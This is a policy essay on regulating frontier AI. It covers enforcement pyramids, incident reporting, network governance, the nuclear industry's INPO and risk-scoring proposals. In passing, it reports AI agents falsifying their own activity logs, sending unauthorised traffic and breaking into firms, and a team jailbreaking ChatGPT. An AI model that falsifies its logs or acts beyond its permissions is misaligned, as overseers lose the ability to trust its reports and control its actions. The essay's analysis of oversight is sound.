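The theory suggests that frontier AI will be hard to control even with a threat of legislation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expected governments to lose control as technology became more complex, as agents organised among themselves, and when several principals wanted different things. Their cases confirmed the last point. In the plastics and paper negotiations, the Commission's environment department wanted legislation and its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, which made the threat less believable. Frontier developers have an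 extremely complex product and a forum of their own, and they deal with authorities in Brussels, Washington and several American states that disagree about how much to regulate.

### The enforcement pyramid

Threats can also make people stop talking. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite asked when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. They began with the political scientist John Scholz's model of regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The firm wants low costs and the regulator wants compliance. Scholz found that the regulator usually does best with tit for tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it when it complies again.

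Braithwaite had arrived at the same advice through fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. The managers he met cared about both money and behaving responsibly, and which mattered more to them could change from one day to the next. Inspectors who started with punishment insulted managers who were trying to behave well, while those who relied only on persuasion were easy to exploit.

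He also found in his fieldwork that people disclosed much more to friendly inspectors than to those who acted like law enforcers. Sometimes a mine's safety director would take a friendly inspector aside, name a danger that head office considered too expensive to fix, and share the files. Some of these informants simply thought it was right to speak up. Others feared punishment and expected the inspector to go easier on people who helped, a reason they wouldn't have had if the agency never punished anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to be "benign big guns" that speak softly because everyone knows they can also punish severely.

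They arrange a regulator's powers in a pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where officials use persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever do so, and the station's owners know this.

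For example, suppose that hiding a fault saves a developer $5 million. The regulator's only sanction is a ban that would cost the developer $1 billion, and the developer expects the regulator to impose it in one proven case out of a thousand. The expected loss is $1 million, so hiding the fault pays. If the regulator would also impose a $30 million fine in one proven case out of three, the expected loss rises to $11 million and hiding no longer pays. But if the regulator discovers only one hidden fault in ten, the expected loss falls to $1.1 million and hiding pays again.

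The EU's powers over AI developers come close to a full pyramid. California has little besides the Attorney General's power to sue.

Tit for tat suits frontier AI in one respect, because a few developers will deal with the same regulators for years. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails when a profit-seeking firm expects to encounter the regulator only once. The evidence that the pyramid works is harder to judge. They cite Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American price-control office in the Second World War and concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply if the threat to the evaders was credible. These figures are one official's impression of shopkeepers and manufacturers in wartime. John Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation*, named after the book, lists more recent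 supporting studies, including one on compliance with disclosure rules, but he is not a neutral compiler because he co-authored the theory.

Detecting faults is a bigger difficulty. An inspector who visits a nursing home can see that the staff have tied a resident to a chair, but a visitor can't see most faults in an AI model.

### Checking what companies report

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised California's SB 53 on this ground in late 2025. The law holds large developers to their published safety frameworks but provides no systematic way to verify that they comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group expects this approach to catch only fairly egregious violations.

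It also pointed out that a company could honestly publish a framework that promised to do almost nothing, since the law sets no minimum. If a developer found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a template for a federal law, so it had reason to stress the defects. Illinois will fill part of the gap with independent audits from 2028. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists audits and an emergency authority among the core provisions of the federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

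Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI deals more specifically with incidents. Kara notes that the public learned about that year's incidents from AI companies, the firms their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. His main example is the Hugging Face attack. Even where a regulator heard about the attack, as in the EU, the rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The voluntary investigations that followed found concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

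Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, which would help investigators establish whose agent did what.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
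6. Test safe harbours as a way to encourage early and candid reporting.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

The first two would probably have covered the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted by mistake. They are less certain to have covered Halden's fault, because a legislature would have to decide whether an unused weakness counts as a near miss or only a vulnerability.

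Compulsory investigation and data preservation depend on each other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the July incident. An investigator who arrived later would need the developer to have kept records that the agents could not alter. American agencies already recommend keeping such records, but a developer can ignore the recommendation.

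The last two recommendations introduce exchange. The regulator offers leniency in return for candour, then shares what it learned with companies that had no part in the incident. Some of this programme was proposed before the incidents. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports on anything the mandate did not cover, and a channel for the public.

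### What officials don't know to ask

A regulator with these powers still has to know what to demand, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Officials with less access would have been unlikely to ask the right question before the audit.

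One solution is to make companies contribute the expertise. Braithwaite proposed this in 1982 under the name "enforced self-regulation". Businesses help to make regulation succeed, as a chapter in *Regulatory Theory* describes it, while the state keeps the central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. SB 53 resembles an incomplete version of this. Developers write the frameworks and the state can enforce them, but it does not set a minimum standard or systematically monitor compliance.

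Kara's proposals offer another way around the problem. If the developer has to keep the logs and an independent investigator can read them afterwards, officials don't need to know in advance which log file will matter. This would help them understand an incident, and perhaps prevent the next one, but it would not have alerted anybody in May that something was wrong.

Even well-informed officials have to write down what companies must report, and those categories can go out of date quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. California set its categories that year, but its officials interpret them as not covering the Hugging Face attack of summer 2026, probably the best-known AI incident so far.

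Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if regulators punish too readily, firms look for loopholes, officials write more specific rules to close them, and inspectors end up chasing simple, visible violations while the underlying problem continues. They advise regulators to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This advice makes their work harder to cite in favour of mandatory AI reporting.

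The usual reply is to let someone change the categories quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give a federal agency the power to adjust which models, developers and incidents the law covers. SB 53 has a weaker provision, an annual report to the legislature with recommended changes to key definitions. Voluntary reports can also help, because they show officials what the mandatory categories leave out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries.

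### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), had plenty of information about the bank. According to RTÉ, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of it between 2018 and 2022, found 382 points that required action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risk. In March 2023, clients withdrew so much money that the bank faced immediate insolvency, and its rival UBS took it over in a rescue that the Swiss authorities supported.

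Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that regulators must use the powers they have. In their account, FINMA used many of its powers over the years but never the strongest one. They add that warnings have little effect if a company doesn't expect an order to follow.

FINMA rejects the suggestion that it held back. It said in its report on the crisis that it had exhausted its options and legal powers. FINMA (2023) said that it took "far-reaching and invasive" measures long before the crisis, and asked for stronger powers. A year later, after a parliamentary inquiry had reported, FINMA (2024) listed what it had lacked compared with regulators abroad: rules that make individual managers responsible, the power to impose fines and to intervene earlier, and more freedom to speak publicly about its work.

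Both accounts could be largely right. FINMA could inspect the bank and order improvements, and in principle it had drastic powers over the bank's licence. But closing a bank of that size would have threatened the wider economy, and FINMA could not fine it. The pyramid lacked mid-level penalties, much like that of the regulator who can only take a television station off the air.

But FINMA has an interest in blaming the law, and missing powers don't explain everything. It had given Credit Suisse a concession on its capital requirements, known as the regulatory filter, on more generous terms than any statute required. The inquiry found the filter lawful, but FINMA acknowledges the criticism that it set no limit on the concession's duration or amount.

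The European Commission could face the same difficulty with a frontier model. It can have a model withdrawn, but if hospitals and banks across Europe depend on it, withdrawal may be almost as hard to carry out as closing Credit Suisse. Defenders of command would answer that this makes fines and temporary restrictions more important, and that the Commission should use them on smaller violations before a crisis. FINMA's experience supports the need for intermediate penalties. It also suggests that the power to compel information is not enough, since documenting 382 problems at Credit Suisse did not save the bank.

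### Could more rules mean less control?

A more radical objection, made by Frimpong (2026) in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, is that organisations under growing regulatory pressure may look better governed while losing control of the AI systems they use. Frimpong describes four ways this could happen. Compliance, legal, ethics and audit departments each acquire part of the authority to decide. Companies set up committees that impress outsiders but can't veto anything. Real control moves to the vendors that supply the AI. Finally, the organisation becomes unable to act decisively, which Frimpong calls authority paralysis.

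Frimpong presents no new evidence that any of this follows from regulation. He says he does not test causal relationships, calls his propositions exploratory, and does not claim that inversion happens in every organisation. He writes mainly about organisations that buy or use AI, such as banks, hospitals and insurers, so his argument applies only loosely to frontier developers. The point about vendors would hold without any new rules, because a hospital that rents a model can't see inside it whether or not the law requires an ethics committee.

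Still, a developer could suffer from the first and last of these problems. Halden's head of safety had to wait for the chief executive to switch a feature off. If the law also required sign-off from a compliance office and a board committee, the wait might get longer. Legislators can reduce that risk by giving one person both the responsibility and the authority to stop a dangerous model. Checking that developers actually make their repairs, as Kara urges, would also make it harder for them to comply through paperwork alone. A regulator could test Frimpong's hypothesis by running unannounced drills before and after a new rule takes effect and timing how long each developer takes to shut down a faulty feature.

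## The view that exchange should lead and command should stay in reserve

All four developers learned of Halden's fault through the industry channel days before the regulator would have heard about it through the chain of command. People who want exchange to lead think most dangerous faults in AI models are like this one, because the people who can understand and repair them work in different organisations and their knowledge goes out of date before an official can collect it. They would have regulators keep their powers but use them mainly against companies that stay out of the exchange or leave a known fault unrepaired.

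Friedrich Hayek made this argument about economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that no planner could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular times and places and only the people there have it. His solution was the price system, through which people learn that tin is scarce without anyone having to explain why. AI faults have no equivalent price, so specialists have to tell each other about them.

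Knowledge about frontier AI models is scattered. A developer knows how it trained a model, a testing institute may know how to break it, and customers know what they have connected it to. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that other companies can train a model further after its release and change what it can do. This knowledge also becomes outdated quickly. In a 2026 article that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, New York Times reporters Satariano and Mozur describe how a team at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the latest ChatGPT's safeguards in about six hours. The institute tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix it and report back. A regulation against one such method would be out of date long before it took effect.

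But the argument is weaker for frontier AI than for Hayek's economy, where millions of people each had local knowledge. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a regulator could put an inspector in each of them. Knowledge of how people use and attack the models is much more dispersed than knowledge of how developers build them, so the case for exchange is strongest after release.

### Three ways to run a network

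Somebody still has to run the exchange. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), complained that scholars treated all networks as if they worked the same way. They described three forms of governance for groups of three or more independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own goals.

Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together and no separate body represents them. In a lead-organisation network, one member coordinates the major decisions, as a hospital might for a group of local clinics. In the last form, a separate body called a network administrative organisation has the sole job of running the network. It may be one person or an office with staff and a board, and either the members or a government can set it up.

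Provan and Kenis predict that each form will work best under different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Thin, and centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate; members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

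The number of members matters because each one may have to deal with every other. Six organisations form 15 pairs, and ten form 45. If one of the ten coordinates the rest, the group needs only nine relationships. Provan and Kenis think shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members. "Shared skills" are those the network needs as a whole but individual members may lack, such as checking quality, settling disputes and dealing with governments.

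They also name three tensions that managers can't entirely remove. Including everyone in decisions builds trust but takes time, and a few members may do most of the work until they burn out. A network also needs legitimacy with both its own members and outsiders, who may want different things from it. A forum that impresses legislators by announcing tough commitments could lose the companies that have to keep them. And a network that adapts quickly may not be stable enough for members to learn each other's strengths and weaknesses. Shared governance favours inclusion, internal legitimacy and flexibility, while a lead organisation favours efficiency, external legitimacy and stability. A separate body balances the first two tensions better but is more formal, and members may resent it as bureaucratic.

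These were propositions, not findings. In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues reviewed 184 empirical studies that drew on the theory, about 85 per cent of them case studies, and concluded that researchers still lack systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions. This conclusion is more credible because Kenis was reviewing work based on his own theory. The table is therefore more useful for identifying what might go wrong in a network than for predicting whether it will succeed.

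### The institutes and the Forum

The international network of AI institutes began close to shared governance, with ten members, already more than Provan and Kenis would advise for that form. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's role is to organise and help shape the work, and there is no sign that it makes the major decisions for the other members. The network is now somewhere between shared governance and a lead organisation.

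Some conditions favour moving further in that direction. Several members of the network also have bilateral agreements. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the one between Britain and Australia provides for staff exchanges, so some pairs probably trust each other more than members do in general. Members' resources are also unequal. Satariano and Mozur report that the British institute has £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, a wide gap even if the sums cover different periods. Members agree more about methods than about purposes. NIST (2026) said that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science.

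A stronger leader would make the network more efficient, but other members might suspect it of serving British priorities. For now the members have kept to a subject they can agree on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced their first joint guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after the network began. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The guidance should help an institute in Nairobi or Tokyo understand a British test, but it doesn't oblige the British to share what they found. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding details such as jailbreaks and data on biological weapons. Another institute would often need those details to reproduce a fault.

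The Frontier Model Forum's member companies set up a separate non-profit with its own staff to administer their joint work. The Forum has few enough members that they could manage by themselves, but rivals benefit from having someone neutral handle confidential reports and talk to governments. Provan and Kenis warn that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to cooperate if competition makes them reluctant to share information. That is probably the Forum's main problem, since its members may all want fewer catastrophes but are also competing for sales.

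### Regulators who talk to each other

Neither network includes many people who can give orders. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, argued for networks of officials who can. In *A New World Order* (2004) she described a paradox of globalisation: problems that cross borders require more government, but people have good reason to fear a distant central authority. She thought part of the answer already existed in the way bank supervisors, securities regulators, environmental inspectors and judges dealt directly with their foreign counterparts, often without diplomats. They exchanged information, helped one another enforce the law and brought their national rules closer together.

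The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors meet, shows how this can work. It can't make law, but in 1988 its members agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, then applied the standard using their own legal powers. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Securities regulators went further in 2002 with a multilateral memorandum on sharing evidence. To join, a regulator must show that it has legal authority to obtain bank and brokerage records and pass them on.

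Slaughter's networks therefore rely on command as well as exchange, since each member can compel companies at home and gets better information for doing so from the others. Most AI institutes have no power to compel anyone, and their memoranda don't require them to acquire it. Her argument would suit a network of the AI Office in Brussels and the new state offices in California and New York better than it suits the testing institutes.

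Kerry and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI policy as a whole. They were responding to proposals for a single global authority, including suggestions from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and OpenAI's leaders for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues thought this premature and proposed a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, where information can take the fastest available route and switch to another if a connection fails. With several bodies working on AI, a delay at one wouldn't stop the rest, and governments could compare approaches and drop those that failed. They also invoke Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the square of its connection points. Much the same arithmetic worried Provan and Kenis, because every additional pair of members can exchange something useful but needs time to do it.

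Their best example is the G7 group of rich democracies. Japan raised AI there in 2016. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, turned the project into ethical principles in 2019, which 44 countries adopted. After ChatGPT came out, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and dozens of other governments supported it. The OECD then designed a way for companies to report on how they follow the code. A small group with similar interests moved first, and others joined without waiting for a treaty.

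This is reasonable evidence that networks can spread principles quickly. It is weaker evidence that they can deal with dangerous faults, because nobody in this example had to decide whether a company should withdraw a model. Redundancy makes a warning more likely to reach someone, but each body that receives it may assume that another is dealing with it. Kerry and colleagues compare AI to internet governance with some caution, since engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterwards. Their institutions also have donors with an interest in the outcome. The article discloses that Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, and that Google gives money to its European partner, CEPS.

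A follow-up, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), expresses more concern about the sprawl. It summarises a private meeting of officials and experts in April 2026. Some participants said that organisations were putting effort into reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving their practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffered most. Participants also called disclosure the foundation of voluntary frameworks, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of how much these frameworks depend on companies continuing to share information. Kerry co-wrote both pieces, and the second still favours connecting the existing bodies over replacing them.

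### Different reports for different readers

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues worked out what a single developer might send through such a system. In cybersecurity, for example, the developer would send a list of its training data and the location of its data centres only to governments. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence that a model can write and deploy malware.

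Kolt and colleagues want specialists from universities and civil society to read developers' reports and to advise governments on what developers should report, especially in fields where officials know little. This responds to the complaint that officials don't know what to ask. But the specialists would need tight security of their own, which many university departments don't have.

Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary version and a regulatory one. The voluntary version relies on limited disclosure, anonymous reports and advance commitments. Developers could also pay a kind of bond when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. The regulatory version adds protection from liability, public money for the agencies that read the reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Exchange can therefore begin without the state, but Kolt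 and colleagues rely on the state to punish misreporting.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has tried something close to this for more than 45 years. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

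Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the mistake could be far more serious at full power. The company didn't pass clear instructions to the other plants. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny described these events in its report on the accident, and recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence and systematically analyse its operating experience.

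The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979 because another accident anywhere might have led the public to reject nuclear power, or the government to take much closer control of it. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one badly run plant could ruin companies that had never dealt with it. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

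INPO is a separate administrative body in Provan and Kenis's sense. Its staff screen reports of events at each plant and send out the lessons, so that other operators would learn from another event like the one at Davis-Besse. They also carry out peer reviews, in which a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. The team watches operators in the control room, follows maintenance crews and interviews managers. It compares the plant with the best industry practice, a higher standard than the legal minimum.

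The team's report is confidential. Since the 1980s INPO has also given each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The utility's chief executive gets the rating, and chief executives learned at a private annual meeting how their companies compared with others. Rees found that embarrassment in front of peers was a powerful motive. A chief executive could dismiss an inspector's opinion of his plant more easily than the opinion of people who ran better plants.

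Insurance gave the ratings financial consequences. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power during long shutdowns. It has required its members to belong to INPO and has considered the ratings when setting premiums. A utility that ignored INPO could therefore lose money even if no public official acted.

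The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every reactor, keeps resident inspectors at the sites, and can fine an operator or close a plant. But it left some matters largely to the industry. In 1985, for example, it decided not to write its own rules on training while INPO ran an accreditation scheme. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that this wasn't enough because Congress had told the NRC to give binding instructions, which limited how far the NRC could keep command in reserve. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993.

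The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO's reviewers had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't make the changes they wanted, and INPO had no power to force it to. The NRC did have the power to close the plant, but first used it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its recovery plans, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator behind it.

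Plants ran more smoothly afterwards. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980, and fewer than two by the early 1990s. But all the utilities had joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC had also tightened its rules after the accident. Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also missed a large cavity that acid had eaten into the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, which workers at the plant discovered in 2002.

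Frontier AI has few of the conditions that helped INPO. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by teaching each other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete and might worry about exposing their secrets. AI developers compete at least as hard. The Forum doesn't inspect or rate its members, and developers don't need a federal licence that an agency could revoke. The industries may share the fear that one company's disaster will hurt them all. INPO's record supports letting exchange lead where a regulator can close the plant, but gives much less support to exchange alone.

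### What happened when sharing was easy

Congress created a closer parallel in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act led CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to offer a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. When one organisation detects an attack, its computers can send the technical traces, such as a malicious internet address or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file, to everyone else in the scheme. The law protected participants from antitrust liability and from lawsuits over what they shared, exempted the information from public records requests, and limited regulators' use of it against them, so few companies could cite fear of punishment as a reason to stay out.

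The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed the programme several times. In his 2020 report, which covered 2017 and 2018, he found that participation and volume had grown but that the information often lacked the context needed to act on it, partly because few participants contributed indicators. In 2022 he reported CISA's claim that volume had risen by more than 162 per cent in the two years after 2018, but said the agency could not validate the figure.

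*CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) found that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Participation fell to its lowest level since 2017. The inspector general blamed much of the drop in volume on one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns. He also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

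This counts against the view that companies will share freely once nobody threatens them. It also weakens the internet analogy, since a network with many routes shouldn't lose most of its traffic when one contributor leaves. Defenders of exchange can reply that CISA built the wrong kind of network. Its automated system sent long lists, with little explanation, to hundreds of organisations that barely knew each other. Banks and power companies also share threats in smaller industry groups where people know who is asking, and some of the missing information may have gone there. This reply is plausible and agrees with what Provan and Kenis say about trust, but it also implies that a legal right to share and a working connection aren't enough to get companies to share.

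### Free-riding, antitrust and trade secrets

Suppose four developers each find one fault a year. Reporting it costs the finder $2 million in staff time and lost sales, and saves each of the other three $1 million. If all four report, each spends $2 million, saves $3 million from the others' warnings and ends up $1 million ahead. But a developer that only listens while the other three report ends up $3 million ahead. If all four reason this way, nobody reports. This is free-riding, and it can happen even when everyone would gain from cooperating.

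Under the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, the silent developer would receive nothing, but it could send a trivial report that cost it $10,000 and still gain nearly the full $3 million. Someone therefore has to judge whether contributions are any good, just as someone would have to judge "good faith" before returning a bond. INPO solved this by sending people to look. Members of a small group may notice who never says anything useful, which is a reason to prefer a forum of six companies to a service for hundreds.

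Even two companies can find it hard to agree to test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2025, but *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the companies came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models but did not.

Antitrust law limits what rivals may discuss. Companies that tell each other about prices, costs or launch dates may find it easier to stop competing, and a court can treat an agreement between them to delay products as an illegal restraint of trade, even if they mean well. The usual reply is that technical warnings are different. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 law added an explicit exemption. Both were written for attacks on computer systems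 and apply less clearly to a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce anthrax, so AI developers would have firmer legal protection with an exemption of their own.

Such an exemption would not have to cover everything. Halden can tell its rivals how the water-plant attack works, and each can repair its own model. But if the safest course were for all four to suspend sales until the repairs were done, a government would have to order the suspension or at least approve their agreement, which is one of the clearest reasons to keep command in reserve.

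Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. Kolt and colleagues propose incident reports that would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and training methods. Other developers could receive a report without the company's name, while governments would know who sent it. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess the name from the tests described, and because there are only a few frontier developers, readers often would.

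Halden's rivals also have a problem that anonymity can't solve. They trained their models in similar ways, so the training method, which Halden most wants to keep secret, may be the cause of the fault. If the report omits it, they could block the known attack but might still be vulnerable to the next version. They could learn more if someone Halden trusts read the full account and told each of them what to check in its own model.

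## The view that an independent body should stand between firms and the state

Some people want a permanent independent body that AI companies would trust with information they are reluctant to give a regulator. The body could use what it learned to help their competitors. The regulator would keep its power to fine or ban for cases the body couldn't settle. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) plays a similar role for American nuclear plants.

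An independent intermediary collects, checks or passes on information between developer and regulator, sometimes with limited powers of its own. If it passes everything on, companies will be as guarded with it as they are with the regulator, but if it passes on too little, the state keeps its formal powers and may never hear about the danger. Proposals for frontier AI include a clearinghouse for warnings, a supervisor who works inside the company, and a private verifier with a government licence.

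### A clearinghouse for warnings

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that finding a danger doesn't mean anyone will act on it, and that reviewing one model at a time can miss a danger building up at several companies at once. Mehta's proposed remedy adapts a scheme published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2024, in which a finder warns a coordinator, who then warns a group of defenders.

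The finder might be a developer's tester, a hired red-teamer (a specialist who attacks a model to expose its faults), an outside researcher or a government evaluator. Finders would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is evading control, security breaches such as theft, and hidden faults in how a model pursues its goals. The coordinator, a government office, would judge how serious each report is, look for similar reports from other companies, and send it to a group that specialises in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have plans ready, such as a plan to cut a model off from the network, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

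These groups would include government evaluators, academics, other outside experts and developers' technical staff. The developers' staff would rotate, and would step aside when their own employer's report came up.

This would fill a gap in the Halden story. If the same kind of jailbreak works at two or more companies within a set period, the coordinator treats it as a sign of a shared weakness, and a group already has the job of responding. But Mehta would begin with models that developers use in-house, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Halden sells its model to thousands of firms, so the scheme would at first cover its fault only if Halden's own staff also used the model at work.

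The clearinghouse is less independent of the state than its position suggests. In Mehta's American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports, and NIST's testing centre would assess them. Neither has authority to demand reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot without enforcement powers, and a later law could build on it. Companies would have to trust the limits on what officials may do with their reports.

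### Putting a number on caution

Mehta also proposes deciding in advance how much caution each model requires. The idea comes from the Basel Committee's rules, which tie a bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets. Riskier AI models would need larger "buffers", meaning more testing, more audits and tighter restrictions. Three measures would determine the size of these buffers.

**Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR)** estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

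ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous system in the industry for A and the most widely deployed for R.

**Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH)** counts how much expert testing a model has had:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of h × ι × α

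Here h is a tester's hours, ι is the tester's independence and α is the tester's level of access to the model, from 1.0 for someone who can examine its internals to 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions.

**The alignment robustness score (ARS)** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and during long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta describes what the tests should cover but gives no formula for combining their results.

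Mehta gives the example of Model X, a research agent used by about 400 researchers at a large developer. It can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, and its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, and the scorers are unsure of both figures, so they use the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, and get 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Mehta intends this result because it penalizes secrecy.

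The example doesn't quite support Mehta's explanation that the incomplete disclosure about tools was to blame. If full disclosure had fixed autonomy at 0.70 and reach had stayed at 0.25, the score would still have been in the strictest tier, at 5.25 × 10^25. If the scorers had instead settled on a reach of 0.15, even an autonomy of 0.85 would have given only about 3.8 × 10^25. The developer would have gained more by showing what the agent was connected to.

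Three groups have tested Model X:

| Tester and access | Hours | Independence | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, full internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team, able to fine-tune the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute, enhanced interface access | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls 412 short. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75, because its safe behaviour breaks down on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer would have to limit the agent's outgoing network traffic to an approved list, suspend its access to the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. No one could reconsider the tier until after an independent evaluation.

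The developer could make up the missing 412 hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or with 412 from the national institute if it gave the institute full access. This gives the developer a strong incentive to grant outsiders access, provided the hours are weighted about right.

Mehta's proposed measures are unproven. The paper reports no experiments, and Mehta describes the access weights, thresholds and tiers as illustrative placeholders that a pilot would have to calibrate. Mehta also concedes that a critic could call the measures estimates based on other estimates that give false assurance. Banks gamed the equivalent figures by choosing favourable assumptions, until regulators limited how far a bank's own calculation could fall below a standard one. Mehta would use standard scoring tables, require developers to disclose their own score beside the standard one, and let outsiders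 audit both.

ECAR is also weak as a warning of industry-wide trouble because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading system. Every company could double its models' reach without changing anyone's score. Mehta's separate index of industry-wide surges adds benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might reveal some of what ECAR misses.

### A supervisor inside the company

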